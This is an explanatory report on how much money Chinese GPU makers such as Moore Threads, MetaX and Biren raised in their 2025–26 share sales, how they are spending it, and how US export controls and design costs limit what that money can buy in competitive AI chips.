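# Can stock-market money buy Chinese GPU makers competitive AI compute?

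## Who raised the money, and what would competitive AI compute mean?

Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX are Chinese companies that design graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the world's artificial-intelligence computing. All four first sold shares to the public between December 2025 and January 2026, two in Shanghai and two in Hong Kong. The companies ("the listed GPU makers") are fabless, meaning they own no chip factories and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC or China's SMIC, to make their chips.

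The American company Nvidia has long dominated the market that Chinese GPU makers want, but the US government has kept its best chips out of China since 2022. That ban sends customers to the Chinese companies, but related US rules also restrict who may manufacture their chips and which parts they may buy. It is therefore unclear how much of the investors' money can produce chips that replace Nvidia's.

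### The companies

Zhang Jianzhong, who used to run Nvidia's business in China, founded Moore Threads in 2020, according to Pandaily's *Moore Threads Lists on STAR Market, Becomes China's First Public GPU Company* (2025). The company makes "full-function" GPUs, which draw graphics and run AI, and its main AI product is the MTT S5000. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million), more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Moore Threads listed on 5 December 2025 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies.

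MetaX was also founded in 2020, by Chen Weiliang, who came from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs. It sells general-purpose GPUs for AI and had begun volume sales of the newest, the C600, by June 2026. MetaX (2026) reported 2025 revenue of 1.64 billion yuan, up 121% from 2024, and a net loss of 789 million yuan. Research and development spending equalled 62% of revenue. The company joined the STAR Market on 17 December 2025, according to its notice about the release of locked-up shares, *首次公开发行网下配售限售股上市流通公告* (2026).

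Biren is a year older. Its co-founders include Zhang Wen, a former president of the AI company SenseTime, and Jiao Guofang, who had worked at Qualcomm and Huawei. It first drew notice in 2022 with the BR100, a chip that LexisNexis says was touted at the time as a domestic rival to Nvidia's advanced processors. Biren now sells its Bili series for both training (building a model) and inference (running a finished one). Its sales took years to pick up. Biren Technology's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) reports revenue of 1.03 billion yuan for 2025, and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports 1.24 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up from 59 million a year earlier. Biren's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026.

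Iluvatar CoreX, the oldest of the four, dates from December 2015 and listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It has a TG series of chips for training and a ZK series for inference, and inference chips now bring in most of its revenue. Iluvatar CoreX's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 946 million yuan, including 654 million from ZK chips and 262 million from TG chips. The company reported a profit of 106 million yuan because of a paper gain of about 756 million on shares it holds in a chip-packaging company. Without that gain, it would have lost about 650 million.

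A fifth company, Enflame, followed on 11 September 2026, when its shares started trading on the STAR Market. It was founded in 2018, and Tencent is both its largest shareholder and its largest customer, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent-Backed AI Chipmaker Enflame Eyes $9 Billion Valuation in IPO* (2026). Chinese media count it among the country's "four little dragons" of GPUs, with Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren, although its chips are specialised AI accelerators of a different design. (An AI accelerator is any chip built to train or run AI models, whether or not it is a GPU.) Enflame's revenue was 990 million yuan in 2025 and 1.12 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Chi's *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies as Enflame Technology lists* (2026).

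These companies are growing but still small. Cambricon, a Chinese AI-chip designer that listed in 2020, took in 6.0 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than Moore Threads, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX combined. Huawei, which has never listed, is a bigger supplier of AI chips than any of them.

### How much they raised

The gross amount of a share sale is the number of new shares times the price. Net proceeds are what the company keeps after paying bank fees, legal fees and other costs.

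| Company | Sale | Date | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Shanghai IPO | December 2025 | 8.00 billion yuan | 7.58 billion yuan |
| MetaX | Shanghai IPO | December 2025 | 4.20 billion yuan | 3.90 billion yuan |
| Biren | Hong Kong IPO | January 2026 | HK$6.42 billion | HK$6.20 billion (5.63 billion yuan) |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong IPO | January 2026 | HK$3.7 billion | about 3.2 billion yuan (estimate) |
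| Biren | Hong Kong placing | July 2026 | HK$7.07 billion | HK$7.04 billion |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong placing | July 2026 | HK$7.07 billion | HK$7.03 billion |
| Enflame | Shanghai IPO | September 2026 | 6.12 billion yuan | 5.7 to 5.8 billion yuan (estimate) |

The Shanghai figures come from Moore Threads' *关于2025年度募集资金存放、管理与实际使用情况的专项报告* (2026) and MetaX's *2026年半年度募集资金存放、管理与实际使用情况的专项报告* (2026), reports that STAR Market companies must publish on money raised from investors.

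Biren raised more than the widely reported HK$5.58 billion. The Star's *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO* (2026) gave that figure, which was correct on the day. The banks then used their option to sell extra shares, raising the total from 284.8 million to 327.6 million, all at HK$19.60.

For Iluvatar CoreX, the gross figure comes from its law firm, Kirkland & Ellis (2026), and the net figure is an estimate from the company's balance sheet. Shareholders' equity grew by 3.45 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the half-year profit and the shares given to staff leaves about 3.2 billion yuan, which is the estimate of the net IPO proceeds. The Enflame estimate is rougher because it assumes that the sale cost the same 5 to 7% of the gross amount that Moore Threads and MetaX paid.

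Excluding Enflame, the listed GPU makers have raised about 32 billion yuan net, or somewhat under $5 billion. More than a third of it came in July 2026 from two placings, which are quick sales of new shares to a handful of institutions. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Challenger Moore Threads Jumps 425% in China Debut* (2025) reports how far one company's shares rose on their first day of trading. A company gets no money directly from such a jump, but a higher share price lets it raise more in its next sale while selling a smaller stake. Biren sold about 13% of itself in January for HK$6.4 billion. Six months later, it sold about 6% for HK$7.1 billion, at HK$46.20 a share. Iluvatar CoreX first sold 10% for HK$3.7 billion, then 5.5% for nearly twice as much.

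More money may come from new listings in Hong Kong. Moore Threads has announced plans for one in addition to its Shanghai listing, and MetaX is preparing the same, according to MetaX's *2026年半年度报告* (2026). The companies are unlikely to run short of capital while investors stay this keen. Most of the IPO money is meant for research and development, while Biren has earmarked 60% of its placing for getting its next products made and sold.

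### How an accelerator comes to exist

To design an accelerator, engineers decide how many calculating units the chip will have, how data will move between them and which number formats they will handle. They then turn these decisions into a layout of tens of billions of transistors. They use specialised design software, most of it from American suppliers, and license ready-made blocks for standard functions. The layout has to suit a particular process node, which is one generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. A design for one foundry's 7-nanometre node cannot be made on another's without changes, so a company that loses its foundry must redo much of the work.

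The next step is tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to the foundry to be manufactured for the first time. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit, and uses them to produce trial chips. On an advanced node this costs tens of millions of dollars, and a serious mistake means paying for much of it again and waiting months for new trial chips.

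In volume production, the foundry prints many copies of the design on silicon wafers 30 centimetres in diameter and cuts each wafer into dies. Yield is the share of those dies that work. Low yield is a particular problem for large AI chips because a bigger die is more likely to have a defect. Nvidia's H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, so only about 60 fit on a wafer. The customer pays the same price per wafer whether it gets 48 good dies at a yield of 80% or 18 at a yield of 30%.

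A processor die is of little use for large models without fast memory next to it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips with thousands of vertical connections running through it, feeds the processor data far faster than ordinary memory could. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging, a further step with its own factories and bottlenecks, joins the HBM stacks and processor dies closely in one package.

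The packaged accelerator then goes onto a board, the boards go into servers, and the servers go into clusters of hundreds or thousands of accelerators with fast links between them. The last step is software. Developers rarely program a chip directly. They work in frameworks such as PyTorch, which call on libraries tuned to the hardware. For Nvidia's chips, those libraries are part of CUDA, the programming platform Nvidia has built up since 2006. Most AI software was written for CUDA first. A rival needs its own equivalent (Moore Threads has MUSA, Biren has BIRENSUPA) and has to persuade developers to move their work to it.

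A fabless company controls the two ends of this chain. It designs the chips and writes the software, and it often designs the server and the links between chips as well. It buys everything in between: masks, wafers, HBM and packaging. Biren's balance sheet for June 2026 is typical. Property, plant and equipment came to 472 million yuan, about 4% of total assets, while the company had prepaid 1,534 million yuan for goods and services, more than three times the figure six months earlier.

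The companies can use the money fairly directly to hire engineers for the ends of the chain. In the middle, money helps only if a supplier has capacity to sell and permission to sell it. The companies seem well aware of this and have begun to tie themselves to suppliers through shareholdings. Iluvatar CoreX invested 100 million yuan in SJ Semiconductor, the packaging company behind its paper profit. Enflame instead sold shares in its IPO to Tongfu Microelectronics, a packaging company, and Hua Hong Grace, a foundry. Stakes of this size are too small to secure more than goodwill. Iluvatar CoreX, for example, owns 0.27% of SJ Semiconductor.

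### The US controls when the companies listed

By the winter of 2025–26, US export controls affected most of the middle of that chain. The best known is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations that nobody may supply with controlled technology without a licence. The department added Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023; MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX were not on it when they went public. Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026) calls Biren's addition to the list a major setback. The setback is major because, for Biren and Moore Threads, the restrictions also cover foreign goods made with American tools or software. Practically every advanced foundry uses these, so TSMC would need a US licence to manufacture for either company. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX avoided those restrictions but still faced controls based on the chip rather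 than the customer. Under the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, an advanced chip made for an unapproved designer is presumed to be a restricted AI chip. Since December 2024 the United States has also required licences for sending HBM to China, and older rules restrict the machines that Chinese foundries need for advanced nodes.

The same rules determine what Nvidia may sell in China, and so what the Chinese companies have to compete with there. What Nvidia may sell has changed more than once. Three days after Moore Threads listed, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers.

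### What "competitive" means

We can judge what 32 billion yuan can buy by three separate tests: performance per chip, the number of chips delivered, and how much real AI work runs on them. A company can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. In their announcements, companies tend to call a chip competitive when some figure on its data sheet is close to one of Nvidia's, which is too loose a standard for this purpose.

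**Performance per chip.** The usual yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), the measure that the US controls themselves use:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length makes chips easier to compare, since most can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The rules count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, take the theoretical peak, and use whichever bit length gives the highest result. They exclude gains from skipping zeros, a shortcut that doubles many of the speeds Nvidia advertises.

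Nvidia's H100, in its standard server version, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

With 8-bit numbers it does 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same answer. The H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for China, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations:

148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

By this measure one H100 equals 6.7 H20s. Nvidia designed the H20 to score below 2,400, one of the thresholds in the US rules of October 2023. The H100, released in 2022, no longer has the top score. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, scores about 36,000.

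TPP leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference. A language model has to read through its stored parameters to produce each word or piece of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from its HBM, so it can read through that model at most 48 times a second. The H20's memory is faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to 57. The H20 can therefore answer a single user faster despite its lower TPP, although the H100 is far ahead in training and other calculation-heavy work. The US government drew a similar conclusion in April 2025, when it began to require a licence for the H20 and for any chip with comparable memory bandwidth. Performance per chip has to include the amount and speed of the memory as well as TPP.

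**Number of chips delivered.** Even an excellent chip changes little if only a few thousand exist. The number of working accelerators that reach customers depends on wafers, yield, HBM and packaging. Revenue is a poor substitute for that number, which is itself misleading if the chips are weak. For example, Enflame sold 64,900 accelerator cards and modules in 2025, making up almost 87% of its revenue, according to Yicai Global's *Enflame's Stock Almost Triples in Value as Tencent-Backed Chipmaker Debuts in Shanghai* (2026). That is roughly 13,000 yuan (less than $2,000) each, while an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Price is a crude guide to performance, but these units should not be counted as 64,900 substitutes for an H100. Multiplying the number of each chip delivered by its TPP and adding up the results gives a better measure.

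**Real AI work.** Installed chips can sit idle, or run far below their peak because the software is poor or the links between chips are slow. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on H100s in 2024, it got about 40% of the theoretical peak, which is a respectable result. Suppose a Chinese cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each with half the peak performance of an H100, and its software gets 20% of that peak out of them. The cluster then does as much work as 2,500 H100s running at 40%, because the weaker chips and the lower utilization each halve its output.

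This is the hardest of the three to check from outside, because most of the evidence comes from the sellers. Biren reported that customers had trained models on clusters of a thousand of its cards, with the same accuracy as on the "industry incumbent" and at a much higher speed. It did not name the customers or the comparison chip. Moore Threads counts more than 800,000 developers on MUSA, but that figure may include people who tried the software only once. Better evidence would be a named model that a customer trained from start to finish on these chips, or repeat orders from a large internet company that already uses them to serve its users.

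## What was the money raised for, and how much has been spent?

A company that wants to list on Shanghai's STAR Market must list in its prospectus the projects it will spend investors' money on, with a budget for each. The budgets add up to roughly the amount the company asks for. The cash then sits in bank accounts reserved for those projects. The investment bank that sponsored the listing may inspect the accounts at any time, and the company regularly publishes what it has spent. Hong Kong listings require less detail, usually just the percentage of the money meant for each of a few broad purposes, so the public record is much fuller for Moore Threads and MetaX than for Biren and Iluvatar CoreX.

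### The plans

Moore Threads set its target five months before it got the money. Dou (2025), in *Moore Threads to Raise USD1.1 Billion in Shanghai IPO*, reported that the prospectus of June 2025 asked for 8 billion yuan. Moore Threads divided this into four parts:

- 2.51 billion yuan for a chip that handles both AI training and inference
- 2.50 billion for a graphics chip
- 1.98 billion for an AI system-on-chip, which combines several kinds of processor on one piece of silicon
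- 1.01 billion for working capital, the money a company needs for day-to-day costs such as wages and supplies

The names of all three chip projects include the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable". Chinese officials use the term for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off.

After fees, the sale raised 424 million yuan less than the plan required. Moore Threads cut the three chip budgets by about 6% each, left the working-capital budget unchanged and promised to cover the shortfall from its own funds.

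Only the first of these projects is aimed directly at the market for AI computing in data centres. It gets 2.36 billion yuan after the trim, or 31% of the 7.58 billion yuan in net proceeds. Graphics chips are for games, design work and video, and systems-on-chip usually go into computers, robots and other devices. Counting all the net proceeds as investment in a rival to Nvidia's data-centre chips would therefore overstate that investment about threefold. The three chips may well share parts of their design, though, so the other budgets have some value for AI.

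MetaX's plan is smaller and more focused on the data centre. It allots 2.46 billion yuan to developing general-purpose GPUs and bringing them into production, with 841 million for the second generation (presumably the C600, which followed the C500) and 1.62 billion for the third. A new inference GPU gets 453 million. The remaining 987 million is for GPU technology for "frontier fields and emerging applications", a vaguely described project with the latest completion date. The plan includes no working capital.

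Biren said it would spend roughly 85% of the money from its Hong Kong IPO on hardware and software research and development. Its net proceeds were 5.63 billion yuan, so that is about 4.8 billion, leaving about 0.8 billion for other purposes such as sales and running the company. Iluvatar CoreX also put most of its IPO money into research and development.

Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren raised a combined 17.1 billion yuan, net, in their IPOs. They assigned about 15.3 billion of it, or 89%, to research and development. If we leave out Moore Threads' graphics chip and system-on-chip and MetaX's "frontier" project, about 10 billion remains for AI chips and their software.

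It is harder to say how much will go on people, because the two Shanghai plans divide the money by project and have no separate lines for hiring or software. Engineers' pay is a large part of the cost of any chip project, and the chip needs software to be usable, so the companies must fund both from the project budgets or from their other money. The plans do not mention sales staff.

None of the four companies set out to build a foundry. A factory for the most advanced chips costs well over $10 billion, more than twice what the four have raised combined, and US rules would keep them from buying many of the machines it needs. The IPO plans therefore leave them as dependent on outside manufacturers as before.

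### Spending so far

The table compares the budgets with what Moore Threads and MetaX had charged to their IPO money. The Moore Threads figures run to 31 December 2025, a month after the cash arrived, and the MetaX figures to 30 June 2026, more than six months after.

| Company | Project | Budget (million yuan) | Spent (million yuan) | Share spent | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | AI training and inference chip | 2,357 | 77 | 3.3% | December 2028 |
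| Moore Threads | Graphics chip | 2,351 | 91 | 3.9% | December 2028 |
| Moore Threads | AI system-on-chip | 1,862 | 0 | 0% | December 2028 |
| Moore Threads | Working capital | 1,006 | 2 | 0.2% | none |
| MetaX | General-purpose GPUs | 2,459 | 439 | 17.8% | December 2027 |
| MetaX | Inference GPU | 453 | 0.2 | under 0.1% | December 2028 |
| MetaX | "Frontier" GPU technology | 987 | 0 | 0% | December 2029 |

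Even these small sums overstate how much new work the IPO money had paid for. Both companies started work with their own money before the IPO, and the rules let them reclaim it from the proceeds afterwards. Of the 170 million yuan that Moore Threads counted as spent by the end of 2025, 168 million was earlier spending that it had not yet reclaimed. Only 2.2 million yuan had left the IPO accounts for the planned purposes. In January 2026 the company reclaimed its earlier spending, which by then had reached 178.9 million yuan for the projects and 17.6 million for the costs of the share sale, according to gmt8press' *Moor Threads* (2026).

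MetaX also reclaimed its earlier spending in January 2026. This accounted for 260 million of the 439 million yuan, with about 159 million for the second-generation GPU and 101 million for the third. New spending between the IPO and the end of June 2026 was only about 179 million yuan.

MetaX will have to spend much faster to finish on time. Its main project has 2.02 billion yuan left and 18 months to run, or about 112 million a month, compared with about 30 million a month in the first half of 2026. An increase of nearly four times is possible because chip development costs are uneven. Early spending goes mainly to engineers and design software, and the large bills for masks and trial wafers come at tape-out. MetaX aims to have one generation of chips in production, one in development and one in planning, so it would expect to pay for its third generation later than its second. The company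 has left all its completion dates unchanged and reported no delay. If the money is still unspent at the end of 2027, uneven costs will be a much weaker explanation for the slow spending.

### The 7.5 billion yuan in the bank

On 12 December 2025, a week after Moore Threads' shares began trading, its board agreed that the company could place up to 7.5 billion yuan of unspent IPO money, 99% of the net proceeds, in low-risk financial products. The permitted products included time deposits, certificates of deposit and structured deposits (bank deposits whose interest depends partly on a market price). All had to protect the original sum and last no more than 12 months, and the company ruled out shares and derivatives.

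The share price fell after the announcement, according to Heartspace's summary of a *Bloomberg* story. Investors were understandably annoyed. Moore Threads had asked them for 8 billion yuan to develop chips that China supposedly needed urgently, and a week later it was preparing to put nearly all of the money in bank deposits, which investors could have done themselves.

The company replied that it funds its projects in phases and could earn a return on money it did not need yet, without changing the original plan. 外汇交易员 (2025), a Chinese financial-news account, carried the statement.

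The reply is fairly convincing. The three chip projects run until December 2028. If Moore Threads spent the projects' budget of 6.57 billion yuan evenly, at about 180 million a month, two-thirds of it would still be unspent a year after the listing. The company may not have needed all the money at once, but share sales are slow and costly to arrange, and a company that is losing money has good reason to take three years of funding while investors are offering it.

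The 7.5 billion yuan was also a ceiling, and Moore Threads held no investment products at the end of 2025. It had 7.40 billion yuan in deposits that it could withdraw at any time, at interest rates of 0.35% to 0.55%. A full year at those rates would earn about 33 million yuan.

MetaX did much the same two months later, in February 2026, when its board approved up to 2.9 billion yuan of such investments, about three-quarters of its net proceeds. By the end of June it had put 600 million yuan into a one-year certificate of deposit and 1.6 billion into structured deposits that matured between August and October. Another 1.27 billion was in ordinary accounts. MetaX could therefore have spent 2.87 billion yuan by early October, from the structured deposits and the ordinary accounts, although a cautious finance department would choose short terms even if it expected no large bills.

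### Is money the limit?

The idle deposits show only that a lack of cash was not holding up Moore Threads' planned chip projects at the end of 2025 or MetaX's in June 2026. Another billion yuan would probably not have brought the chips out any sooner.

The IPO accounts cover only part of what the companies spend, so unspent IPO money doesn't mean they have more than they can use. The rest of the business was using cash quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Moore Threads paid out 1.49 billion yuan more on suppliers, staff and other running costs than it received from customers. This operating cash outflow was twice as large as a year earlier and almost nine times what the company had charged to its IPO projects by the end of 2025. It also exceeded the whole working-capital budget in the company's IPO plan.

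Moore Threads paid out 1.49 billion yuan more than it took in during the same quarter, even though it made a small profit of 29 million yuan. Research cost about 369 million, too little to explain the outflow. When a company roughly breaks even on paper but pays out this much more than it takes in, most of the difference has usually gone into stocks of parts and chips, advance payments to suppliers, or sales that customers have not paid for yet.

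MetaX's operating cash outflow also rose, from 883 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 1.30 billion in the first half of 2026. The company attributed the increase mainly to much higher payments for goods and services. It reported a profit of 612 million yuan, but this came from a gain of 926 million on financial assets. Excluding one-off items, it lost 49 million.

Moore Threads had 7.60 billion yuan unspent in its IPO accounts at the end of 2025. At the first quarter's rate of outflow, its operations would use up that much in about 15 months. This comparison is crude, since one quarter may be unusual and the company has other funds, but it suggests that a fast-growing chip company can spend the proceeds of a record IPO sooner than one would expect from the size of its deposits.

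The companies are not supposed to use money reserved for research projects to buy wafers for chips already on sale unless they formally change the plan, but they can use it to free up other cash. When MetaX took 260 million yuan out of its IPO accounts to repay itself for earlier research, it could then spend that money on anything. IPO money also frees up cash whenever it pays for research that the company would have done anyway. MetaX spent 525 million yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026 and charged only 178 million to the IPO projects, so it has room to shift more of the cost to them. It also had substantial assets before it listed, as the IPO supplied less than a third of its 13.2 billion yuan in net assets at the end of 2025.

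A more pessimistic explanation for the deposits is that the companies cannot spend the money because they cannot get foundry capacity or memory. The accounts neither support this nor rule it out, because a project waiting for a foundry and a project at an early stage look the same in a table of spending. A shortage would show up later as missed completion dates or requests to move money to another purpose, and neither company had reported either by the dates in the table. In April 2026 Moore Threads added two more subsidiaries to its AI and graphics projects, saying this would help them progress, which suggests that those projects had not stopped.

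### Back to the market in 2026

The companies sought more money before they had spent the first round. Biren and Iluvatar CoreX were the first to do so, in July 2026. Biren had raised its IPO money mainly for research, but it set aside 60% of its HK$7.04 billion placing for making and selling its next products, citing its commitments to suppliers.

The IPO plan left at most 15% of the proceeds, or about HK$0.9 billion, for anything other than research and development. The placing provides far more, with about HK$4.2 billion for production and sales.

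Biren's growth explains much of this. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 21 times that of a year earlier, and a fabless company has to pay for chips long before its customers pay for them. The wait is longer still if suppliers with more customers than capacity ask for deposits. If a company sells 4 billion yuan of accelerators a year that cost 2 billion to make, and pays its suppliers nine months before its customers pay, it has 1.5 billion yuan tied up at any time. To double its sales, it must find another 1.5 billion, even if every chip is profitable.

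MetaX and Moore Threads want to raise more money by listing in Hong Kong, while keeping their Shanghai listings. MetaX announced its plan in June 2026, and its board and shareholders have approved it. The shareholders' approval lasts 24 months. When MetaX published its half-year report, it still needed permission from regulators in mainland China and Hong Kong. Moore Threads announced its plan on 9 August. At that point, its shareholders had yet to vote on it, according to Internet Info Agency's *Moore Threads Plans H-Share IPO in Hong Kong* (2026).

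MetaX gave its capital strength, international reputation and expansion abroad as reasons for a Hong Kong listing. Moore Threads cited its international strategy, its management and the need to attract researchers, according to Zhitong Finance's *Moore Thread (688795.SH) plans to go public in Hong Kong* (2026). Unlike Biren, neither company cited supplies. Companies tend to give general reasons like these at this stage and have to be more specific in a prospectus. Hong Kong dollars are also easier than yuan to spend on foreign licences and parts, which may be part of the attraction.

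Biren has announced a shift from research to supply. MetaX and Moore Threads have not, but their cash flows show evidence of the same shift, with payments for goods growing much faster than spending on the IPO projects. If their Hong Kong prospectuses set aside large sums for wafers, memory and packaging, their stated plans will match what they were already doing in the first half of 2026.

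## Can money buy a competitive chip design?

Design is the part of the chain where the new money should help most, since it consists mainly of engineers' work.

### What a design costs

The 2025 budget of Cambricon, the AI-chip designer that listed in Shanghai in 2020, shows how the cost divides. Cambricon planned to spend 2.90 billion yuan (over $400 million) on a family of chips for large models:

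- about 1.53 billion on engineers' wages
- 401 million on design software and licensed circuit blocks
- 21 million on equipment
- about 740 million on other development costs, presumably for the most part masks, trial wafers and testing
- about 205 million on everything else

Wages are 53% of the total. MetaX spends nearly the same share on wages. In the first half of 2026, it spent 525 million yuan on research and development, including 285 million on pay for research staff.

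Western estimates are of the same order. In 2018 International Business Strategies, an American consultancy, put the cost of designing a chip at about $298 million at 7 nanometres and $542 million at 5 nanometres. A company that pays Chinese salaries and reuses its earlier work can spend less.

MetaX's half-year report gives the full cost of each of its main projects, including work that IPO money did not pay for.

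| MetaX project | Planned total (million yuan) | Spent by June 2026 | Spent in first half of 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation GPU (C500) and upgrades | no fixed total | 1,861 | 179 | On sale |
| Second-generation GPU (C600) | 1,370 | 589 | 164 | Volume production |
| Third-generation GPU | 2,040 | 352 | 144 | In development |
| Graphics chip | 1,100 | 652 | 11 | In development |
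| New inference GPU | 578 | 27 | 27 | In development |

MetaX had spent 589 million yuan on the C600 by the time it reached volume production, less than a third of what the C500 line has cost. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the C500 figure includes more than two years of improvements after launch. Still, a first generation is bound to be expensive, because the company has to create its own instruction set, calculating units and links between chips, which later generations can build on.

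A chip keeps costing money after it reaches the market. In the first half of 2026, MetaX spent more on upgrading the C500 and adapting it to customers' needs than on either of the newer generations. A company with three generations in use has to support all three, so its research spending rises even if each new chip costs no more than the last.

Faults can also raise the cost of a design. At $30 million, a second tape-out would add about 15% to the C600's budget, and the months of delay might cost more than that in lost sales. MetaX says it developed three GPUs between 2020 and 2025 with one tape-out each, a good record that is probably due more to the founders' experience than to the company's budget.

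A working chip can fail commercially too. Enflame's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), its written answers to the Shanghai exchange before its listing, reports that the company had designed its second-generation chips for the AI models of the early 2020s. After ChatGPT's success, customers wanted chips for large language models, which need more memory and computing power. In 2023 Enflame wrote down its unsold second-generation chips by 126 million yuan.

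Design software is the one large budget item that Chinese GPU makers may be unable to buy even if they have the money. Biren and Moore Threads are on the Entity List, so American suppliers need a US licence to sell it to them. For several weeks in mid-2025, the US government required a licence to sell design software to any customer in China.

The listed GPU makers have raised 32 billion yuan, enough to develop about 15 new chips at the planned cost of MetaX's third generation.

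### How many years of research the money buys

Moore Threads raised 7.58 billion yuan net in Shanghai. Moore Threads' first-quarter report (2026) gives research spending of 369 million yuan for the three months to March:

7,580 ÷ 369 ≈ 20.5 quarters, or about five years

The answer is out of date because research spending rose from about 400 million yuan in the second quarter to 571 million in the third, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, the money would last 3.3 years. If spending then grew by 56% a year, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, the money would last about 2.3 years.

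Moore Threads' research spending was flat at about 1.3 billion yuan a year for the three years before 2026, then reached 1.34 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company attributes the increase to faster work on Huagang, its next generation of GPUs, according to 卜 (2026), in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*. The listing probably helped, since a company with billions in cash can run more projects at once.

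However, Moore Threads may not need the IPO money for research. Its gross profit (revenue minus the cost of the goods sold) was 1.77 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, about 430 million more than it spent on research. Its operations still used 3.31 billion yuan of cash over the same period, and the figures in *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* (郑, 2026) account for practically all of it. Inventory of parts and chips grew by about 2.03 billion yuan, advance payments to suppliers by 0.82 billion and unpaid customer bills by 0.56 billion. By September the inventory was worth 3.36 billion yuan, more than the company's revenue for the nine months.

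Nvidia spent more than $18 billion on research and development in its financial year to January 2026. Moore Threads' entire net proceeds would fund spending at that rate for about three weeks, and the 32 billion yuan raised by all four companies would last about three months.

The ratio exaggerates Moore Threads' disadvantage somewhat. Nvidia's budget also pays for networking equipment, central processors, car computers and a wide range of software. A follower also saves money because it can see which of the leader's ideas worked. But Nvidia can pay for several attempts at the same problem and release a new generation about once a year. With 2.3 billion yuan a year, Moore Threads has to choose between projects, and it has chosen to develop graphics chips and systems-on-chip alongside its AI chips.

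### The engineers

MetaX had 747 research staff in June 2026, 106 more than a year earlier. Seven in ten had a master's degree or a doctorate, and eight in ten were under 40. Their pay averaged 381,000 yuan in the first half of 2026, or about $110,000 a year. That was 6% less than a year earlier, so MetaX has apparently not had to raise salaries to grow, though it may have lowered the average by hiring mainly junior engineers. For comparison, Nvidia had about 27,000 people in research and development in January 2025.

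Moore Threads has 1,122 employees, according to Morningstar's *Moore Threads Technology Co Ltd*. The company does not seem to have used its larger research budget mainly for hiring. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent 123 million yuan more on research than a year earlier, but cash pay across the whole company rose by only 28 million yuan. Preparations for the Huagang tape-out could explain the difference, although the company has not said so.

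A listing also helps a company pay employees in shares as well as cash. Listed shares are a more convincing offer than shares in a private company that may never list, because employees can eventually sell them on the market. Moore Threads recorded about 353 million yuan of share-based pay in 2025, more than a quarter of what it spent on research that year.

The senior people came from the American companies that the newcomers hope to replace. Zhang Jianzhong of Moore Threads spent 14 years at Nvidia, according to TrendForce's *China's largest STAR Market IPO of 2025, Moore Threads, Goes Public* (2025). MetaX's founder, Chen Weiliang, came from AMD and has designed GPUs for more than 20 years. His co-founder Peng Li was the lead architect of several high-end GPUs, and his other co-founder, Yang Jian, specialises in graphics and in software for high-performance computing.

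All of them joined before the share sales. More money can pay for more engineers on the teams they lead, but few people have taken a large GPU from initial design to volume production, and Huawei, Cambricon and the big Chinese internet companies want them too. For the next few years, the four companies will probably depend on the experience they had before they listed.

### How the chips compare

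The table compares the Chinese chips with Nvidia's. TPP is the measure of computing power used in US export controls. A dash means no figure is reliable enough to compare.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Node | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads S5000 | 8,000 (if the speed is for 8-bit numbers) | 80 | 1.6 | — | Shipping |
| Moore Threads Huagang generation | — | — | — | — | Announced December 2025 |
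| MetaX C500 | about 4,000 | 64 | 1.8 | — | Shipping |
| MetaX C600 | — | 144 | — | Chinese process, node not named | Shipping since mid-2026 |
| Biren BR100 | 16,400 | 64 | 1.6 | 7 nm | Announced 2022, no volume sales |
| Biren Bili series | — | — | — | — | Shipping |
| Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 100 | 2,350 | 32 | 1.2 | 7 nm | Launched 2021 |
| Iluvatar CoreX current TG and ZK series | — | — | — | — | Shipping |
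| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 128 | 3.2 | 7 nm | Shipping |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | — | Announced 2025 for launch in early 2026 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 96 | 4.0 | 4 nm | Released 2024 for China |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | 4 nm | Released 2024 |
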